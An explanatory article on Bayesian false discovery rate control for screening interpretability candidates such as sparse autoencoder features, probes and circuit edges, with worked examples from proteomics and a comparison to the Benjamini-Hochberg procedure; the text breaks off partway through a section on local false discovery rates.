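# Bayesian false discovery rate control for screening neural network features and probes

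## What is being screened, and what counts as a false discovery?

Bayesian false discovery rate control is a statistical method for choosing which findings to report from a study that tests many hypotheses at once. For each hypothesis, the analyst computes the probability, given the data, that there is no effect worth reporting. The analyst then reports as many findings as possible while keeping the average of their probabilities below a chosen limit, such as 10 per cent. Such methods are routine in genomics and brain imaging, where one experiment can produce tens of thousands of tests. Interpretability research, the study of how neural networks work internally, now involves testing on the same scale.

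At every layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers want to know which parts of the model carry a given piece of information or produce a given behaviour. Their candidates are mostly sparse autoencoder features, probes and circuit components.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction is called a feature, or latent, and its activation is zero on most inputs. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

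Features come without labels, so researchers have to search for the ones that matter. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes such a search in OpenAI's GPT-4o. Emergent misalignment is a model's tendency to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on narrowly bad data, such as wrong advice. The researchers ranked 2.1 million features by how much their average activation rose after the fine-tuning and kept 1,000. They then steered the model with each of these, adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and selected the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) also selects candidate features and then steers with them, but in smaller open models, two of which have dictionaries of about 131,000 features.

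A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from activations at one place in the model. Nobody knows in advance which place is best, so researchers fit probes in many places and compare them. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) probed attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, for truthfulness. It ranked all the heads by probe accuracy on validation data and intervened only on the top-ranked heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads to rank. More recently, *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) maps probe accuracy over every head for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and *HalluTracer* (2026) fits a probe to every head in a layer and keeps the one that scores best on the training data.

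A circuit is a set of components and connections between them that researchers claim produces a particular behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for circuits with an algorithm named ACDC. It works backwards from the output through the network's connections, or edges. At each edge, it swaps in the activation from a corrupted prompt, which lacks the cue for the behaviour, and measures how much further the model's predictions move. If the extra movement is below a threshold τ, the algorithm deletes the edge. In GPT-2 Small, on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the continuation has to be a later year, ACDC kept 68 of 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had found.

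Each of these studies is a screen, meaning that it tests many candidates with one method and reports those that pass. A rank cut-off or a threshold like τ determines how many pass, but we still don't know how many of those passed by luck.

### The arithmetic of chance

One public SAE for the small language model Pythia-70M has 32,768 latents at a single layer. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses it to look for features that track the sentiment of film reviews. Suppose that none of the latents has anything to do with sentiment, and that a researcher tests each for correlation with the positive or negative label at the usual 5 per cent level. A test at that level gives a false alarm one time in twenty, so the researcher should expect

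32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638

"sentiment features". If the tests are independent, the count will seldom stray more than 80 from that figure.

Some vocabulary makes this precise. A null is the hypothesis that a candidate has no effect, or none larger than a stated size; the word also covers a candidate for which the hypothesis is true. The clause about size matters with large samples, because with enough text a test will pick up correlations far too small to care about. A hit is a candidate that the screen reports. Write R for the number of hits and V for the number of hits that are truly null. The false discovery proportion is

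FDP = V / max(R, 1),

which is the share of false hits in one particular screen, and zero if there are no hits. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of the FDP over repetitions of the whole study. The familywise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least one, that is, of making any false hit at all.

Suppose 300 of the 32,768 latents truly track sentiment, and the test detects 80 per cent of them, giving 240 true hits. At a p-value threshold of 0.05, about 1,623 of the other 32,468 latents also pass. The FDP is then around 1,623 / 1,863, or 87 per cent.

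A target FDR limits the average FDP over repetitions, and the FDP of any single screen may be above or below the target. Enkhbayar's screen reports 129 hits at a target FDR of 10 per cent, but this doesn't justify the paper's suggested claim that "at most 10% of our 129 discoveries are false positives". A candidate's failure to pass also doesn't show that it is null. Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, criticise brain images that blank out everything under the threshold, because doing so treats weak evidence of an effect as evidence of no effect.

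A screen could limit the FWER instead of tolerating some false hits, but it would lose power. The simplest FWER method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the error level by the number of tests, so each of the 32,768 latents would have to reach a p-value of about 0.0000015. Many real but modest effects would miss that threshold. In an exploratory screen, a false hit wastes a follow-up experiment, while a missed feature may never be examined again. The persona-feature search could use a loose first stage because all 1,000 candidates went on to steering.

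*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* argues that FDR control suits fields with very large numbers of routine tests, such as genetics and neuroimaging, better than fields where accepting one hypothesis can sway the whole conclusion. If every candidate is null, any hit brings the FDP to 1, so the FDR equals the probability of at least one hit, which is the family-wise error rate. An intermediate standard limits the probability of making k or more false hits, where the researcher chooses k. Carlson (2025) applies this standard in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, after using SAE features to turn survey answers and other texts into roughly 10,000 hypotheses about which concepts appear in them.

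Bayesian error control starts from a single candidate and needs three more terms. The prior is the probability of a hypothesis before the test result is known. For a latent picked at random from the example above, the prior probability of tracking sentiment is 300 in 32,768, or 0.9 per cent. The likelihood is the probability of the observed result under each hypothesis. A significant result has probability 0.8 if the latent tracks sentiment and 0.05 if it is null. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood, and rescaling so that the two products add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each hypothesis after seeing the result. The posterior is 13 per cent for a real effect and 87 per cent for the null, the same 87 per cent as before. Stronger evidence can overcome a low prior: a result 1,000 times more probable under a real effect than under the null would raise the probability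 of a real effect from 0.9 to about 90 per cent. In a real screen, the analyst does not know the figure of 300 and has to assume it or estimate it from the data.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

A well-known warning about uncorrected screens comes from neuroscience. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels, and the standard analysis runs a test in each one. For a 2009 conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people in social situations. They asked it to judge what emotion each person was feeling.

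At a threshold of p < 0.001 without correction, 16 of 8,064 voxels were significantly more active during the photographs than at rest, including a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. About eight would be expected by chance. False positives in such data also tend to cluster, because neighbouring voxels share noise and the usual preprocessing smooths them together. With control of either the FDR or the FWER, no voxels remained significant, even at a relaxed error level of 25 per cent.

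The threshold that produced the salmon's brain activity was commonly used. In a journal article on the same experiment, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 fMRI studies from 2008 in *NeuroImage* had corrected for multiple comparisons, so about a quarter had not. At one conference poster session, only 9 of 42 had corrected for them.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the dead salmon experiment with BERT, a language model, using randomly initialised weights and no training. The researchers fed it 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews, averaged the activations over each sentence, and reduced each layer to its principal components, the directions along which activations vary most. They then correlated every component with the sentiment label and marked those with p < 0.05, deliberately without correcting for multiple comparisons. This procedure found "sentiment"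 components in the untrained network's layers. The researchers do not expect these components to survive a standard correction such as the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, so in this respect the result matches that of the salmon study.

In the same figure, simple probes on the random network's layers also predicted sentiment better than chance on held-out sentences, a result with no counterpart in the salmon study. Random layers scramble the input but preserve some information about which words a review contains, and those words correlate with sentiment. The association is therefore real, and a correction for multiple testing should not remove it. But it does not show that the network has learned to represent sentiment.

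### Four claims behind one hit

Whether a hit is false depends on what someone claims about it. Reports of screens tend to shift between four claims, each with its own null hypothesis.

| Claim about the feature | Null | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Association with a label | The activation is independent of the label | Correlations or differences in means over labelled inputs |
| Association given the other features | The activation carries no further information about the label beyond what the other features carry | Tests that include all the features together |
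| Causal effect on the output | A stated edit to the feature leaves the output unchanged | Ablation (removing the feature), steering, swapping activations between prompts |
| Presence only in trained networks | The finding is no stronger than in the same network with random weights | The same analysis on randomised copies |

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) gives a small example in which several of these definitions of a null feature disagree. An activation has two coordinates that are exact copies of each other, and the output equals the second. The first coordinate predicts the output perfectly, but editing it has no effect, so it is associated with the output but causally null. Given the other coordinate, neither adds any information about the output, so both are null for conditional association, even though the second alone determines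 the output. A screen for conditional association could therefore control its error rate and still miss the only coordinate that affects the output.

Something similar happens in real models. Guo and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and it answered "Turkish" with probability 0.349. A feature-importance method that allows for dependence between latents, followed by a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, had selected 39 latents for the task. Removing the top-ranked latent barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after the main analysis to illustrate a contrast, so it is weak evidence alone. Their aggregate results are stronger evidence. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, they compared two ways of predicting whether removing a latent would raise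 or lower the probability of the answer. Predictions from the model's gradients, which measure the output's sensitivity to small edits, had the right sign in 91 to 97 per cent of the cases where removal had any effect. Predictions from a linear probe had the right sign in 17 to 35 per cent of them, counting a prediction of no change as wrong.

Part of the reason is that the probe covered only the last token of the prompt. A latent that is active earlier but inactive at that token looks irrelevant to the probe, though it may still affect the output substantially. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the selected latents had a non-negligible estimated causal effect but a predicted effect of roughly zero. Screening for association at the probed token therefore misses some features that have a causal effect, and also picks out some that have none.

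Whether a causal null is true depends on the edit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network in which two components, A and B, each copy a binary input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Setting only A to zero doesn't change the output, because B still copies the input, and the same is true with A and B swapped. A screen that removes one component at a time would therefore declare both null, although together they determine the output. But forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 flips the output, so A is not null under that edit.

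This kind of redundancy seems common in circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five Pythia models, varying how common the tokens in the prompts were. The circuits contained different edges but were functionally interchangeable, and even repeated runs under the same conditions kept different edges. An edge's absence from one circuit is therefore weak evidence that the edge is null.

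Any of these findings can also be compared with results from a network with random weights, to test whether it reflects learned structure. In the dead-salmon experiments, probes on every layer of a trained BERT predicted sentiment better than chance, but on every layer they failed to significantly outperform probes on re-randomised copies of the network. Those layers are therefore non-null for association, but were not shown to be non-null for learned structure. A causal effect does not establish learned structure either, because editing the activations of a random network will generally change its output too.

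Some researchers keep these claims apart. Templeton and colleagues ask separately whether a concept is reliably present when a feature is active, which they call specificity, and whether intervening on the feature changes behaviour in the relevant way. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, make a related distinction between explaining a feature by the inputs that activate it and explaining it by the outputs it promotes. Enkhbayar's paper is less careful. Its null is that a latent has no association with sentiment given the other latents under test, but it describes its 129 hits as "genuine" features and contrasts them with spurious patterns that are not computational mechanisms, even though the procedure doesn't test for a mechanism.

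An error rate applies only to the null hypothesis that the researcher tested. Suppose a researcher screens features for association with a label, controls the FDR at 10 per cent, and reports the 100 features returned as causes of a behaviour. Over repeated screens, the proportion of hits that lack the association will average at most 10 per cent. But any number of these 100 features, from none to all, could have no causal effect on the behaviour.

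## How does a threshold on posterior probabilities limit false discoveries?

After choosing a null, a researcher has to decide which candidates to report. Morris, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Bayesian Analysis of Mass Spectrometry Proteomic Data Using Wavelet-Based Functional Mixed Models*, give a rule that needs only the probability, given the data, that each candidate's effect is larger than some chosen size. They devised it to compare blood samples from cancer patients and healthy people, but it works for any screen that produces such probabilities.

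The probabilities come from the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each range of effect sizes, given the data. Realistic models rarely have a formula for this distribution, so software draws thousands of samples from it, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk that visits each region of possible values in proportion to its posterior probability. Each sample contains one plausible effect size for every candidate.

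The researcher chooses δ, the smallest effect worth reporting, and α, the target for the average share of hits that are false. The rule then has three steps.

1. For each candidate i, estimate the posterior tail probability p_i, which is the share of samples in which the effect is larger than δ in either direction. If 1,900 of 2,000 samples are beyond δ, then p_i is 0.95.
2. Sort the candidates from the highest p_i to the lowest.
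3. Go down the sorted list, keeping a running average of 1 − p_i, the probability that a candidate is null. Report the longest list whose average is at most α.

In symbols, if p_(1) is the highest probability, p_(2) the next and so on, the number of hits is the largest k for which

[(1 − p_(1)) + (1 − p_(2)) + … + (1 − p_(k))] / k ≤ α.

If the first candidate has an error probability above α, there are no hits. The running average never falls as the list grows, because each new candidate is at least as likely to be null as those before it. The researcher can therefore stop checking candidates once the average exceeds α.

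The rule relies on what Newton, Wang and Kendziorski (2006), in *Hierarchical Mixture Models for Expression Profiles*, call the dual character of posterior probabilities. A candidate's posterior probability of being null determines whether it goes on the list, and is also the probability that listing it is a mistake. A p-value doesn't give that probability, because its calculation assumes that the null is true. Newton and other colleagues had used this property in 2004 to choose a cut-off based on the average error of a list of genes, and Morris and colleagues describe their own rule as similar in principle. Biologists still use versions of the rule, for example in *scCODA is a Bayesian model for compositional single-cell data analysis* and *Bayesian Integrative Detection of Structural Variations With False Discovery Rate Control*.

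### A worked example

Take seven candidates and a target α of 0.10.

| Candidate | p | 1 − p | Running total of 1 − p | Running average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.027 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.076 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.113 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.13 | 0.161 |

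The researcher reports five candidates, with an average error of 0.076, because a sixth would raise the average to 0.113. The fifth has a 20 per cent chance of being null, which is twice the target. It gets in because the candidates above it are nearly certain and leave room under the average. (Read literally, the published formula admits only candidates strictly above the cut-off, which would drop the fifth. In a screen of thousands this usually makes little difference.)

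A fixed cut-off of 0.95 would admit only the first three candidates, with an average error of 0.027. Going from three hits to five adds an expected 1.70 real effects and 0.30 false ones. *A Bayesian model selection approach for identifying differentially expressed transcripts* reports a similar trade-off in genetics. Its fixed cut-off of 1 − α kept the FDR well below the target but sometimes found few of the real effects, so the paper offers the running average as a less conservative choice. A fixed cut-off of 1 − α can never produce a longer list than the running average does, because if every hit has an error probability below α, so does the average.

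Because the rule uses a running average, adding near-certain candidates can let weaker ones pass. Suppose the same screen also includes ten candidates with p = 0.99, perhaps features that were already known. The total expected error is now 1.23 over 17 candidates, an average of 0.072, so all 17 pass. Candidate 7 becomes a hit at p = 0.55, although the evidence for it hasn't changed. The full list meets its target, but the seven original candidates have an average error of 0.161. Anyone who reports only the new findings should recompute the average for those findings alone.

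### Why the average error stays below the target

The proof first holds the data fixed. The list of hits and its length R are then fixed too, and the only uncertainty is about which hits are null. Let N_i equal 1 if hit i is null and 0 otherwise. Given the data, the expected value of N_i is 1 − p_i. The number of false hits, V, is the sum of the N_i over the list, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Therefore

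E[FDP | data] = E[V | data] / R = (sum of 1 − p_i over the hits) / R ≤ α.

If the list is empty, the FDP is zero, so the bound still holds. The quantity on the left is the Bayesian FDR, though *Empirical Bayes cumulative ℓ-value multiple testing procedure for sparse sequences* (Abraham, Castillo and Roquain, 2021) calls it the posterior FDR and uses "Bayesian FDR" for its average over datasets.

Expected values add up like this whether or not the candidates are independent, so dependence can change how widely the FDP varies but not its expected value. The variation can be large even with independent candidates. In the worked example, if the candidates were independent, the probability that all five hits are real would be 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.66. The Bayesian FDR is 7.6 per cent, but the FDP would be zero about two times in three and at least 20 per cent, which is above the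 target, the rest of the time.

The other half of the proof averages over datasets. Imagine drawing a set of true effects from the prior, generating data from them in the way the model describes, running the screen, and then repeating the whole process many times. For every dataset the expected FDP is at most α, so the overall average is at most α too:

FDR = E[ E[FDP | data] ] ≤ α.

*A Unified View of False Discovery Rate Control* (Wen, 2018) states the same relation between the two error rates. *False Discovery Rate Control via Bayesian Mirror Statistic* (Molinari and Thoresen, 2025) adds that the relation requires a correct model, including a correct share of nulls. If the model is wrong, the running average may still be below α, but the probabilities being averaged are wrong.

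The proof holds for any list that was chosen using only the data and has an average error of at most α. Many shorter lists qualify, but the rule's list has the highest expected number of real effects, because the top k candidates have the largest total p_i of any k candidates, and making the list longer only adds to that total. Wen credits a 2006 paper by Müller and colleagues with the general result that thresholding posterior probabilities is the optimal way to control the Bayesian FDR.

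### When the true effects are fixed

The guarantee averages over true effects that vary according to the prior, but the effects of the features in one trained language model are fixed, whatever prior an analyst chooses. A researcher might want a guarantee that, for those fixed effects, the screen's FDP will average at most α over repeated samples of text, but the proof doesn't provide one.

The actual proportion of false discoveries can be far higher than the calculated Bayesian FDR. Suppose each candidate's test statistic has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for a null and on 3 for a real effect, and that the prior gives each candidate a 50 per cent chance of being real. A candidate's posterior probability of being real then exceeds 0.9 when its statistic exceeds about 2.23, which happens for 1.3 per cent of nulls. If all of 10,000 candidates are in fact null,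 the rule at α = 0.10 will report at least the 128 or so that exceed this threshold. All of these discoveries are false, although the calculated Bayesian FDR is at most 10 per cent. The proof still holds because it concerns an average over the prior, under which the probability that all 10,000 candidates are null is 1 in 2^10,000, so such cases contribute practically nothing.

An analyst who looked at those 10,000 statistics would soon notice that far fewer than half were near 3. Empirical Bayes methods use this information by estimating parts of the prior, such as the share of real effects, from the screen's own data. Castillo and Roquain (2018), in *On spike and slab empirical Bayes multiple testing*, showed that such posteriors can control the FDR for fixed effects when few of them are non-zero.

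Abraham and colleagues then studied the running-average rule in a setting where each observation is a fixed true effect plus independent normal noise, and the null is an effect of exactly zero. The number of non-zero effects grows with the number of candidates, but their share shrinks towards zero. The analyst estimates the prior share of non-zero effects by maximum likelihood. If the non-zero effects are strong enough, the rule's FDR converges to the target and the proportion of real effects it misses goes to zero.

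This guarantee is much stronger than the one averaged over the prior, because it holds for any fixed set of effects that meets the theorem's conditions. However, a screen of language model features may have many weak effects, correlated measurements and a null that allows for small effects, and the theorem covers none of these.

### The rule in a cancer study

Morris and colleagues applied the rule to blood serum from 139 patients with pancreatic cancer and 117 healthy people. A mass spectrometer measured the abundance of particles of different masses in each sample, producing 256 spectra, each with intensities at 12,096 locations along the mass axis. They wanted to find locations where the two groups differed, which might correspond to proteins that could serve as markers of the disease.

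The researchers modelled each spectrum as a curve, with one term for the effect of cancer and others for the four batches in which the laboratory had processed the samples. The batch effects were about as large as the cancer effect, so the posterior probabilities depended heavily on modelling the batch effects well. The researchers set δ to a 1.5-fold difference in intensity and α to 0.10. With 2,000 posterior samples, the rule produced a cut-off of 0.595 and flagged 506 locations, which formed 16 continuous regions.

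With a target of 10 per cent, the threshold was 0.595, so the weakest flagged locations had about a 40 per cent chance of not differing by 1.5-fold. As in the worked example, they passed because most of the others on the list were much more likely to differ.

The posterior probabilities also provide estimates of how much the screen missed:

- Sensitivity, the share of real effects that the screen finds, is the sum of p_i over the hits divided by the sum of p_i over all candidates.
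- Specificity, the share of nulls that the screen correctly leaves out, is the sum of 1 − p_i over the non-hits divided by the sum of 1 − p_i over all candidates.

In the seven-candidate example, the sensitivity is 4.62 / 5.87, or 0.79. In the cancer study, the sensitivity was 0.716 and the specificity was 0.996. The average p_i among the locations that the rule did not flag, which Morris and colleagues call the false negative rate, was 0.016. These figures imply roughly 455 real differences and 51 false ones among the flagged locations, and about 185 real differences among the remaining 11,590.

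All of these numbers come from the same model as the hits, so they can't reveal a mistake in the model. But an earlier analysis of the same experiment had also picked out the study's three strongest regions, and further laboratory work had identified the proteins behind two of them, a fragment of an apolipoprotein and serum amyloid A. The laboratory work shows that these peaks correspond to real proteins, but it's weaker evidence that the proteins differ between patients and healthy people in general, since both analyses used the same experiment.

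The error rate also depends on what is being counted. The target applied to locations, not regions. If five of the 16 regions were false and each of those five contained ten locations, 50 of the 506 locations would be false, just under 10 per cent, but 31 per cent of the regions would be false. A dictionary with several near-copies of one feature raises the same problem, because a researcher who counts each copy as a hit may get a very different error rate from one who counts distinct concepts.

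A smaller study in the same paper shows that the threshold can miss many real effects when data are scarce. The researchers implanted tumours from one of two cancer cell lines into the brains or lungs of 16 mice and took two spectra from each mouse. They looked for two-fold differences at 7,985 locations, with α = 0.05. The cut-off rose to 0.874, and the estimated sensitivity was only 0.204. Results below the cut-off had an average probability of 0.469 of being a real two-fold difference, so limiting false discoveries meant leaving out many effects that were about as likely to be real as not.

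### Choosing the smallest effect that counts

The need for a δ above zero is partly technical. Many models spread their prior smoothly over all possible effect sizes, so an effect of exactly zero has probability zero. If δ were zero under such a prior, every p_i would equal 1 and every candidate would be a hit. *Robust Bayesian Modeling with Adaptive Posterior FDR Control for Large-Scale Data* (2024) likewise states that the analyst has to specify a critical value above zero before calculating the posterior probability that a gene's activity differs between conditions.

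Newton and colleagues avoid δ by using a mixture model, which gives each gene some positive probability of no difference at all between two conditions. The posterior probability of "no difference" replaces 1 − p_i, and the rest of the rule stays the same. Tadesse, Ibrahim and colleagues (2005), in *Wavelet Thresholding with Bayesian False Discovery Rate Control*, also based their decisions on posterior probabilities of the nulls, to separate signal from noise in data such as brain spectra. Molinari and Thoresen point out that mixtures restrict the choice of prior, and that their discrete parts make the computation more cumbersome when there are many candidates.

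A threshold on size is also meant to leave out effects that are real but trivial. The earlier analysis of the pancreatic data had highlighted one peak, at 4,284 daltons, as statistically significant. Morris and colleagues estimated its difference at only 1.22-fold, so their screen left it out by design. That counts as a missed discovery only if a 1.22-fold difference matters.

Raising δ can only lower each p_i or leave it unchanged, so the list can't get longer, but its order can change. Suppose candidate A has a normal posterior with mean 1.0 and standard deviation 0.1, and candidate B has one with mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1. At δ = 0.5, A has a tail probability of almost 1 and B has one of 0.86. At δ = 1.2, A falls to 0.02 while B is still at 0.62. Raising δ therefore shifts the ranking from precise estimates towards large, uncertain ones. A researcher who tries several values and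 reports the most appealing list is making an extra choice that the stated α doesn't describe, so it's better to fix δ in advance or show the results for every value tried.

A candidate can pass a low cut-off simply because its effect is uncertain. If a posterior is centred on zero and its standard deviation is twice δ, about 62 per cent of it lies beyond δ in one direction or the other, which would have been enough to pass the cut-off of 0.595 in the pancreatic study. Few readers would regard this as a discovery, although if the prior is right, the 62 per cent is also right and the candidate probably does have a sizeable effect in some direction. One remedy is to calculate the probability for each direction separately and use the larger, which would be 31 per cent here.

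The rule ignores how far a candidate exceeds δ, so one just above δ and one ten times larger count equally if their tail probabilities are the same. *Bayesian decision theoretic multiple comparison procedures* reports this problem in a search for short protein fragments that bind to particular tissues in mice. Controlling the expected FDR took no account of how much a fragment's count had increased, so the researchers turned to a second method that weights candidates explicitly.

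### Setting costs instead of an error target

The choice of α can seem arbitrary, and decision theory offers another way to arrive at a cut-off. The analyst states how bad each kind of mistake is and then minimises the expected cost. Muller, Parmigiani and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Sample Size for Multiple Testing*, did this for studies of gene expression, and used the same costs to decide how many measurements to make in the first place. Chandra and Bhattacharya (2016), in *Asymptotic Theory of Dependent Bayesian Multiple Testing Procedures Under Possible Model Misspecification*, write out one of their loss functions:

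loss = c × (number of false hits) + (number of missed effects).

The constant c is the cost of a false hit relative to a miss. Because the loss is a sum over candidates, the analyst can decide on each one separately. Reporting candidate i has an expected cost of c(1 − p_i), and leaving it out has an expected cost of p_i. Reporting is cheaper when

p_i > c / (1 + c).

The cut-off is fixed once we choose c, which is how many times worse a false hit is than a miss. If the two mistakes are equally bad, c is 1 and the cut-off is 0.5. If a false hit is nine times as bad as a miss, the cut-off is 0.9. *A Bayesian discovery procedure* (Guindani, Müller and Zhang, 2009) derives the same form of rule from a loss that combines the numbers of true and false positives.

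Both approaches rank candidates by p_i and cut the ranking somewhere, but under the additive loss the cut-off doesn't depend on the other candidates. Adding ten well-known features to the worked example would not change the decision about candidate 7. Under an FDR target, the cut-off depends on the other candidates in the screen, and so does c, the implied badness of a false hit relative to a miss. Solving φ = c / (1 + c) gives the value of c for a cut-off φ. The pancreatic study's cut-off of 0.595 corresponds to treating a false hit as about 1.5 times as bad as a miss, and the mouse study's 0.874 corresponds to treating it as about seven times as bad. The stricter target in the mouse study explains part of this difference, and the different sets of posterior probabilities explain the rest.

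An analyst can also build the FDR into the loss. *FDR and Bayesian Multiple Comparisons Rules* (Muller, Parmigiani and Rice, 2006) starts from a loss that controls the realised share of false hits, and derives a cut-off that depends on the gaps between successive posterior probabilities in the sorted list. The appropriate loss depends on how the list will be used. If each false hit wastes one follow-up experiment, and every experiment takes roughly the same resources, the additive loss fits better. If readers will treat the list as a catalogue and want to know how much of it to believe, an FDR target is easier to explain. A laboratory that can run exactly 1,000 follow-ups, the number in the persona-feature search, could take the 1,000 candidates with the highest p_i and publish the average of 1 − p_i alongside them.

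### Sampling error in the probabilities

The proof treats each p_i as exact, but in practice it is a proportion of G posterior samples. If the samples are independent, its standard error is

√( p_i (1 − p_i) / G ).

If the 2,000 samples in the pancreatic study were independent, the standard error of an estimated posterior probability p would be about 0.011 at the cut-off of 0.595 and 0.002 at p = 0.99. Successive MCMC samples tend to be similar, which makes the real error larger. Morris and colleagues reduced this problem by running ten separate chains and keeping only every fifth sample.

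If all 2,000 samples are beyond δ, the estimated p_i is 1 and the estimated chance of error is zero, which can't be right. Morris and colleagues replace any such value with 1 − 1/(2G), here 0.99975. This convention doesn't bound the chance of error, because a candidate with a true error probability of 0.0015 still has about a 5 per cent chance that all 2,000 independent samples fall beyond δ.

Wen considers it a serious drawback that Monte Carlo methods limit the absolute error of a small probability but not its relative error, so an estimate of 0.001 could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Wen prefers an empirical Bayes approximation whose relative error shrinks as the number of tests grows. This imprecision seems to matter less for the running average at ordinary targets. When α is 0.10, most of the expected error in a list tends to come from candidates whose chance of being null is 10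 or 40 per cent, and doubling a few values of 0.001 hardly changes the average. The imprecision matters more when α is very small.

Selection can bias the error estimate more when there are too few samples. Suppose 1,000 candidates each have a true p_i of 0.90 and the analyst draws only 20 independent samples. About 12 per cent of the candidates will show no exceptions, since 0.9 to the power of 20 is 0.12. These go to the top of the ranking with an estimated error of 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, when the true figure is 10 per cent. Candidates whose p_i is overestimated tend to rank higher, so the running average of the error is too low. The analyst can draw far more samples, or choose the list with one set of samples and recalculate its average error with a second, independent set, whose sampling errors did not affect the selection.

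## How does this rule relate to the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure?

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is the standard way to control the false discovery rate (FDR), and it uses p-values instead of posterior probabilities. A p-value is the probability, if the null were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the FDR and proved that the procedure controls it. The procedure is older, and *A comparison of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with some Bayesian rules* (2008) credits it to Seeger and Simes.

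For m candidates and a target α, it has three steps. (P stands for a p-value here, to keep it apart from the posterior tail probability p.)

1. Sort the p-values from the smallest, P_(1), to the largest, P_(m).
2. Find the largest k for which P_(k) ≤ kα/m.
3. Report the first k candidates.

Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, which compared 15 outcomes such as bleeding and death. The ten smallest p-values, with α = 0.05, were:

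| k | P_(k) | Threshold, kα/15 | 15 × P_(k) / k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0033 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.0004 | 0.0067 | 0.003 |
| 3 | 0.0019 | 0.0100 | 0.010 |
| 4 | 0.0095 | 0.0133 | 0.036 |
| 5 | 0.0201 | 0.0167 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.0278 | 0.0200 | 0.070 |
| 7 | 0.0298 | 0.0233 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.0344 | 0.0267 | 0.065 |
| 9 | 0.0459 | 0.0300 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.3240 | 0.0333 | 0.486 |

The fourth p-value is the last one under its threshold, so the procedure reports four outcomes. A Bonferroni correction, which applies a threshold of 0.0033 to every outcome, would exclude the fourth, a reduction in deaths. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the k-th smallest p-value is always k times the Bonferroni threshold, so in a screen of 32,768 latents that produces 240 hits, the cutoff is 240 times the Bonferroni threshold.

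A candidate can miss its own threshold and still pass, because the procedure uses the largest k whose p-value meets its threshold. If α were 0.065, the sixth p-value would exceed its threshold of 0.026, but the eighth would be just under its threshold of 0.0347, so all eight candidates would pass.

The last column shows what the procedure has in common with the posterior rule. If all 15 outcomes were null, an average of 15t would have p-values at or below a cut-off of t. Dividing 15t by the number of hits gives a rough upper estimate of the share of hits that are false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure picks the longest list for which this estimate is at most α. The posterior rule likewise picks the longest list for which its running average of error probabilities is at most α.

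### Why the procedure works

If the null candidates' p-values are independent of each other and of the non-null p-values, the FDR is at most α × m₀/m, where m₀ is the number of nulls. The proof uses the fact that a null p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

Take one null candidate, and let K be the number of hits there would be if its p-value were 0. K depends only on the other p-values, so it is independent of this one. The candidate is a hit exactly when its own p-value is at most Kα/m, and the list then has K members. Whatever K is, this has probability Kα/m. When it happens, the candidate adds 1/K to the false discovery proportion, so on average it adds

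(Kα/m) × (1/K) = α/m.

Adding this up over the m₀ nulls gives α × m₀/m.

This argument needs no prior and holds for any fixed set of real effects, however strong or weak. It relies on independence, although later work extended the theorem to some kinds of positive dependence.

### Local and tail-area rates

Efron (2008), in *Microarrays, Empirical Bayes and the Two-Groups Model*, connects the procedure to posterior probabilities. In the two-groups model, each candidate is null with probability π₀ and produces a test statistic z. The statistic has density f₀ if the candidate is null and f₁ if it is not, so the density over all candidates is

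f(z) = π₀f₀(z) + (1 − π₀)f₁(z).

Bayes' rule then gives two different false discovery rates. The local rate is the probability that a candidate is null given that its statistic is exactly z:

fdr(z) = π₀f₀(z) / f(z).

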